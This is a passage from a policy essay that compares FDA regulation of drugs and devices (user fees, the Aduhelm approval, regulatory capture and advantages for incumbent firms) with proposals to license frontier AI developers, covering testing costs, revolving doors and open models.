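Two renewals in particular affected the evidence used in drug reviews. The 1997 renewal confirmed that the FDA could accept one well-controlled trial plus supporting evidence, where it had usually expected two trials. The 2012 renewal created new categories of drug that qualified for quicker handling. Companies no longer had to show that a drug was better than existing treatments to get a faster review, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Danny Finley wrote for the Petrie-Flom Center that, in the same renewal, manufacturers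 negotiated for the FDA to consider data from outside the usual controlled trials. Critics feared that companies could manipulate such data more easily.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the FDA's need for the fees may give industry an advantage in these talks. But counting the changes that favoured industry does not establish that the fees caused them. Congress might have passed many of them anyway, and some, such as shorter reviews, were also popular with patients.

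The public has a much smaller part in the process. Since 2003 the FDA has held separate meetings for patients, consumer groups and other outsiders while it negotiates with companies. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues studied the minutes of 22 of these meetings in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (2026), and describe the meetings as mainly listening sessions built around presentations by FDA staff. At the meetings for the 2022 renewal, 45 of the 54 participants they examined had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to the drug industry.

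The latest talks, for 2028 to 2032, followed the same pattern. Industry and the FDA needed 127 sessions to agree on the letter, according to *BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026). In one session, the two sides proposed and accepted changes to the letter's wording line by line, according to the FDA's minutes. There had been seven meetings in the public series by 20 May 2026. The seventh lasted half an hour and was held to confirm that the negotiations had ended, according to the FDA's minutes. Participants asked the agency to publish the changes in the law that it would recommend to Congress, as well as the letter. The FDA said that it would consider this, but that it had not published such recommendations in the past.

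Industry also won a concession on where companies run their trials. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people abroad. By April it was instead proposing a discount for testing the drug in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The administration still got a version of the policy it wanted, so the companies did not decide the policy alone.

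Some terms of the proposed letter could affect the standard of evidence, though none openly lowers it. Akin Gump describes a plan to hire an outside firm to study first reviews and recommend, among other things, how to send fewer letters turning applications down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the plan in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), arguing that the FDA sends too many such letters about drugs it will eventually approve. Many of these letters concern problems at factories, which earlier meetings might solve without harm to anyone. But the FDA could also send fewer letters by asking for less evidence. The proposed letter would also make permanent a pilot in which companies work with the agency on new endpoints for rare disease trials. The public could comment on the proposals until 16 October 2026, five months after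 the negotiations closed.

### Aduhelm

Finley and other critics cite the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm (aducanumab) as evidence of industry influence. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. Later data from one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other trial showed no benefit. FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen on the application, and the two sides presented it to the agency's outside advisers in a joint document. In November 2020, ten of the eleven advisers voted against treating the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

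The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 anyway, on grounds that it had not asked the advisers to vote on. It used accelerated approval, which lets the agency approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit to patients. For Aduhelm, the surrogate was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The company must normally run another trial after approval to confirm the benefit, and the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to do so (Herder 2023, *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*). Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year. It stopped selling Aduhelm in 2024, after poor sales and continuing doubts about whether the drug worked, and ended the confirmatory trial early.

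Members of Congress investigated the approval as possible capture, and the FDA's closeness to Biogen gave them good reason. But Herder, who drew on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials, thinks the problem goes well beyond one company. He argues that review deadlines lead staff to focus on the next application and neglect the trials that should follow an approval. One official told him that a promising new therapy is "the squeaky wheel that gets the grease."

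In 2000, for example, the FDA granted accelerated approval to an earlier leukaemia drug, gemtuzumab, and let the company design the confirmatory trial. The trial did not start until 2004. It found no benefit, and some patients died from the treatment. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010, though a lower dose later proved effective. In the first 25 years of accelerated approval, companies or the FDA withdrew only five of 93 approved uses for cancer and blood diseases.

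Herder proposes stopping the review clock until the company and the FDA agree on the confirmatory trial. He also proposes that a body independent of both design these trials and decide which drugs pass. The deadline would then no longer give the FDA a reason to postpone the question of whether a drug works.

### Pressure from patients and Congress

Patient activists, as well as drug companies, have sought faster approvals and more flexible evidence. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, groups such as ACT UP pressed the FDA for earlier access to treatments and insisted that patients should have a say in which risks they took, as *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy* recounts. Largely in response to that crisis, the FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, the rule under which it later approved Aduhelm. The first user fees had not yet arrived, so companies did not buy the rule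 with them.

Patients have also fought to keep drugs on the market. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Genentech's cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer. The follow-up study did not convince the agency that the drug worked for that disease. When the FDA moved to withdraw that approval, Genentech and some patients opposed it at a public hearing. The commissioner withdrew the approval anyway, but one official described the experience to Herder as "Armageddon". Officials who remember such a fight may hesitate to start another, even if no company has influence over them.

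Congress has also wanted drugs to reach the market faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* covers 1,355 products approved from 1980 to 2022 and treats this as an explicit goal of the laws passed since 1983. Review times fell sharply in the first years of user fees, and the median reached 9.9 months after the 2012 law.

This history weakens the claim that industry alone lowered the FDA's standards, but industry may still have had influence, because companies often support patient groups that ask for the same things they do. "Regulatory flexibility" came up in 18 of the 22 public meetings that Ziaks and colleagues studied, more than any other subject. Some groups with industry ties would surely have asked for it anyway, since their members are ill and have few treatments, but it is impossible to tell from the minutes how many.

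### Shared staff and shared tests in AI

An AI regulator would have far fewer people to recruit from than the FDA does. Khan argues that a credible tester of frontier models has to hire people who have worked at the leading labs, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. She calls a revolving door "close to unavoidable". People have already moved in both directions. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had led a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left for Anthropic in 2025.

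Moves from government AI testing to the labs are more worrying than moves from the FDA to drug companies because there are so few labs. The FDA reviewers Yang studied handled applications from 452 companies, which helps explain why so few had reviewed a future employer's drug. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, so a government tester who later joins one will very likely have tested its models.

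In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes that AI researchers serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. They would bring current knowledge, but a researcher who plans to return to a lab in two years has a more definite reason to avoid offending it than an FDA reviewer has to avoid offending a company they might join one day. Khan points out that the plan includes no rules on conflicts of interest or waiting periods before a return to industry. A long waiting period, however, could put off the best candidates, who would have few other places to use their skills. Barring researchers from testing a former employer's models would be easier to accept, but it might leave a small team with nobody qualified to do the test.

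The labs could have even more influence over the tests themselves. Researchers can check a surrogate endpoint for a cancer drug by seeing whether patients live longer, but there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that AI regulators would have to judge, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of it with frontier developers, academic researchers, security agencies and foreign partners. The developers would also supply some of the measurements.

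CAISI would formally own the resulting methods, but Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. A strict law would do little if the labs had helped write a test that their models could easily pass. She accepts that CAISI needs the labs' advice, since they have most of the knowledge. To limit their influence, she wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, keep the final decision on what they contain, and consult openly before binding standards change. For this to work better than the FDA's renewal talks, CAISI would have to consult the public while it was still writing the tests, before it agreed on them with the labs.

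## Whether approval rules protect established firms

Most of the evidence that drug companies have captured the FDA concerns leniency, which helps small companies as well as large ones. Approval rules protect established firms from competition only if newcomers find the rules harder to meet than established firms do.

Compulsory trials are harder for small companies to afford, but approval could also favour incumbents in other ways. A company that has won approval before knows what the agency expects. The agency may also trust companies it knows and approve their products faster. A captured agency could increase these advantages.

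In theory, an agency could be too easy on incumbents and too hard on newcomers at the same time. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a regulator that knows less about a product than the company submitting it. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, which can test more cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. The model's bias comes from differences in testing costs, so it could arise without lobbying.

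### The fee and the trials

The FDA's application fee, now $4.6 million, is a small part of the cost of bringing a drug to market. A 2020 paper by Moore and colleagues, summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist, estimated the cost of pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, for 101 recently approved drugs. The median was $48 million per drug, about ten times the fee, and trials for a quarter of the drugs cost more than $102 million. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, by Wouters, McKee and Luyten, reports estimates of the average cost of developing a drug that range from $314 million to $2.8 billion. The fee is about 1.5% of even the lowest estimate.

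Abolishing the fee would therefore do little for newcomers, especially since the FDA can already waive it for a small company's first drug. The main barrier is the trials, but companies would run some of them even without the FDA, because doctors and insurers also want evidence, so only part of the $48 million is a cost of regulation.

### Large and small drug companies

The best evidence that the FDA's rules protected established drug companies from competition comes from Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*. He used trends in British companies' research productivity to estimate how American companies would have done without the FDA's rules, which Congress had tightened in 1962. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and their sales gains from reduced competition outweighed that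 loss. The result depends on British companies being a fair comparison, and it describes the industry of several decades ago. It supports the claim that strict rules can enrich incumbents, but it does not show that incumbents influenced the rules.

Large companies have also won approval faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) looked for the reason in the records of 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. Unlike most earlier researchers, they included drugs the FDA had not approved, which increased the large companies' estimated advantage. They found no consistent evidence that signs of political influence, such as lobbying budgets, were associated with faster approval.

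By one estimate, two other causes explain as much as 70% of established firms' advantage. Familiarity, the larger of the two, explains 30% to 55%. Approving a dangerous drug does lasting damage to the FDA's reputation, so the agency has a reason to wait for more information about each application. It needs less when it already knows how carefully the company works. Familiarity can help even a company whose safety record is slightly worse than average, because the agency knows what to expect.

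The other cause was getting to a disease early. Patients press hard for the first treatment, but much less once they have one. After the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, for example, the pressure for more AIDS drugs fell and later ones took longer to approve, at least until 1992. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues tested this idea in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), using 1,080 drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006. Later entrants to a market took longer to approve. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review.

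Capture could produce the same pattern if the first companies in a market used their influence to slow the rest. But the delay varied with the disease and hardly at all with the company, which points to pressure from patients. The delay grew after the 1962 law and did not change when user fees began in 1992, so the fees do not seem to have given early entrants extra protection. The sample contains only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it cannot show whether later entrants were more likely to fail to win approval.

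A start-up that is first to treat a disease would also benefit from this effect. The effect protects large companies more than start-ups only if large companies are better at being first, or at choosing diseases with well-organised patients, as Carpenter and colleagues thought they might be.

It is unclear how long the large companies' advantage lasted. The 2004 paper cites Mary Olson, who found in 1999 that it had recently disappeared. But *FDA Serves Status*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an analysis of 884 applications from 1990 to 2004 in which drugs from the top 15% of companies by scientific standing spent about 200 fewer days in review than those from a typical company. These findings could both be right, since scientific standing is not the same as size.

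### Medical devices

The first company to enter a medical device market is at a disadvantage. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first maker of a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than later makers. She estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. The data cover 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier version of the paper.

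Pioneers' longer wait for approval had little to do with how novel their technology was, but it shortened considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. The delay apparently came from the agency's uncertainty about what to ask for. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they could least afford the delay. The process therefore favoured later entrants over the first company in each market, but it may also have discouraged companies with less money from entering first.

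A more direct test is to see which companies enter the market when the rules are relaxed. The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies, which found that getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $75 million in the strictest class, which usually requires clinical evidence, and $24 million in the middle one. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone or moved later.

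When the FDA moved devices from the strictest class to the middle one, the number of entrants that had never submitted a device rose by 600%. Entry by companies that already had other devices rose about fivefold, so the strict rules had kept out many established companies too. The move from the middle class to the lightest increased newcomers' entry by 72% and did not affect entry by established companies. In both cases, innovation increased most among smaller companies with less experience of the FDA. Rogers concludes that knowledge of how to deal with the agency stays inside the companies that have it, giving incumbents with many products an advantage.

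These results are stronger evidence of a barrier than the studies of approval times, because they include companies that strict rules had discouraged from applying. Relaxing the rules also did not significantly increase serious injuries. But Rogers studied established devices, whose risks the FDA had years to learn about, so the results are weak evidence about whether relaxing rules on a new technology would be safe.

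### Small companies that sell to large ones

Despite these barriers, most new drugs now come from small companies. *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S* (2025), by the health data company IQVIA, covers companies with less than about $200 million a year in research spending or $500 million in sales. These companies originated 65% of the new drugs launched worldwide from 2020 to 2024, up from 43.5% in 2005 to 2009. Excluding drugs launched only in China, the recent figure is 58%. Small companies also filed the FDA application for 126 of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States from 2020 to 2024.

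In May 2023, the day after Altman's Senate testimony, the economist Joshua Gans argued that a successful AI start-up would have to either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a licence. If licences were hard to get, the incumbent could also pay less for the start-up. New companies could keep appearing and the industry would still become an "incumbents' club", as he thought had happened with biotechnology companies and large drug makers.

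Small drug companies often sell themselves to larger ones. Of 176 that launched their own drugs in the United States over the past decade, larger companies later bought 58, according to IQVIA. Another 21 stayed in business but licensed the drug to a larger company, and 69 kept both the drug and their independence. But all 176 had already put a drug on the market, so the 58 did not sell to avoid the FDA's review of that drug. They may have needed a larger sales force, or their investors may have wanted a return on their investment.

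Small companies' sales of their drugs before approval fit Gans's argument better. IQVIA's *Emerging and established biopharma renegotiate the value of clinical innovation* (2019) reports that small companies' drugs generally reached the market faster if a larger company acquired them. But small companies were also selling fewer of their drugs early, and launched 55% of the products they had originated from 2013 to 2018, compared with 41% in the five years before. The FDA required approval throughout, so approval alone cannot explain how often small companies sell.

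The comparison with AI also depends on what the licence covers. The FDA approves drugs rather than companies, so a company with ten approved drugs must still seek approval for the eleventh. If an agency licensed each AI model, a start-up that sold itself to an incumbent would gain money and experienced staff, but its next model would still need approval. If a licence covered everything a company develops, the incumbent would be a much more attractive buyer because its licence would cover the start-up's future models.

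### Testing costs for AI developers

The effect of fixed costs in AI depends heavily on thresholds. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the tests required for a licence cost $20 million per model, whatever its size, and lawmakers are considering exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train.

| Developer (hypothetical) | Training budget | Testing cost without the exemption | Testing cost with the exemption |
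|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $1 billion | 2% of budget | 2% of budget |
| Start-up | $50 million | 40% of budget | None |
| The same start-up after growing | $110 million | 18% of budget | 18% of budget |

Without the exemption, the tests would hardly matter to the lab but might stop the start-up from building its model. The exemption solves that problem until the start-up's training budget reaches $100 million, when it would owe $20 million. This is the "tollbooth" that Khan warned of in her reading of OpenAI's blueprint. Some start-ups would keep their budgets just below $100 million, and others might look for a buyer, as Gans predicted.

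Lawmakers could make the jump smaller by charging developers in proportion to their spending. At 2% of its training budget, the larger start-up would pay $2.2 million, and taxpayers or the biggest labs would have to cover the rest of the $20 million cost of its tests. If the start-up raised $1 billion to compete at the frontier, the tests would take 2% of its budget, the same share as for the lab, and would be a minor obstacle compared with raising the money.

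Delay could cost a newcomer more than the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, would require a developer to get permission before training, agree on a list of requirements with the regulator during training, and then show through tests that the model met them. An established lab could live on revenue from its older models while it waited, but a start-up with nothing on sale would have to pay its staff with investors' money. The device studies suggest that clear, published requirements would shorten the wait, and newcomers would probably gain most from them because they have the least experience with the regulator.

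### Concentration and open models

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to develop the best models, which would itself be dangerous. If thousands of applications run on the same model, they share its security flaws. If many employers use the same hiring tool, it may reject the same applicant everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan also regard the labs' lobbying for licences as a form of capture. If it succeeded, the companies would have more power in policy debates and could dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

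They also doubt that governments could enforce licences for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimate that Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023, could be trained for less than $1 million. This is hard to reconcile with their first argument, because a licence that developers can easily ignore gives incumbents little protection. Both arguments could hold if law-abiding competitors obeyed the rule and malicious developers ignored it, but the public would then get less competition and little added safety.

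Licensing could be especially hard on open models, which anyone can download and modify. These models compete with the leading labs' paid products, but a developer that gives its model away has no sales to cover the cost of testing, and it cannot recall the copies if a regulator later reverses its decision. Because users can change the models, Carpenter also asks which adaptations should count as new products. Counting too many would make the industry much more expensive to regulate, while counting too few would let risky versions escape review. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that companies that build on someone else's model often lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it as thoroughly as the original developer could.

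Supporters of licensing reply that most developers would never need a licence. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in an influential 2023 case for regulating frontier AI, would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. This would exempt most start-ups and open models, but not open models at the frontier, which compete most directly with the leading labs.

The cost of computing also keeps most companies out already. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. Carpenter and Ezell see reasons to expect a few dominant companies with or without regulation. Having so few companies could make AI easier to license, because the regulator has to know who is developing what. But a regulator used to overseeing a few labs could also have little reason to admit another.

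But Carpenter and Ezell also think that better algorithms could let smaller organisations build powerful models, and that these organisations would be less able to comply with demanding rules. Licensing would protect incumbents most in that case, because computing costs would no longer keep competitors out. A threshold based on a company's size would keep the market open. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a company needs a licensed verifier only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so a start-up with no sales would be exempt however capable its model was. A threshold based on capability would cover a start-up's dangerous model, but it would also impose the cost of compliance just as the start-up became a serious competitor. Lawmakers cannot fully avoid this trade-off, though they could reduce it by paying for small companies' tests.

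Gans would prefer to have developers register and then hold them liable for harm that occurs. This would be cheaper for newcomers, but Rogers found that when the FDA moved devices to the least regulated class, and their makers lost a legal defence against injury claims, safety improved mainly at larger companies. Small companies had less to fear from lawsuits because they could go bankrupt instead of paying in full. An AI start-up could not pay for a catastrophe either, so the threat of liability would restrain it less than it would a large lab.

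### What the labs have asked for

If the labs wanted licences to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have kept asking for them. In 2023 they seemed to want them. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that shortly after Altman called for licensing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar call. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was "too important not to regulate", a statement that supports regulation but not specifically licensing. *Certified Safe* also counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the public supporters of approval regulation that year.

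The labs did not hold to these positions. OpenAI had dropped its request by May 2025, and Anthropic proposed a government veto in 2026 but retreated from it within four months. These reversals count against the idea that the leading labs have steadily pursued licences to keep out rivals. The labs also do not act as a bloc, since in June 2026 Anthropic was asking for a power that OpenAI's plan left out.

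The shifts do not show what the companies wanted in 2023. OpenAI may have been sincere and later changed its mind about the risks, or about how far it could trust the government with a veto. It may also have asked for a licence because it expected Congress to do nothing and wanted to look responsible. Public statements are weak evidence of what companies lobby for in private. Companies that stop supporting licences may also still seek favourable rules. Compulsory tests would be a small burden on the labs if they helped design them and the government could not use the results to stop a release, and the tests might reassure the labs' customers.

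A licence could also protect the labs whether or not they wanted one. The largest drug companies in Thomas's study profited from rules that Congress had tightened because of thalidomide. An AI disaster could likewise lead Congress to require licences that the leading labs had stopped asking for.
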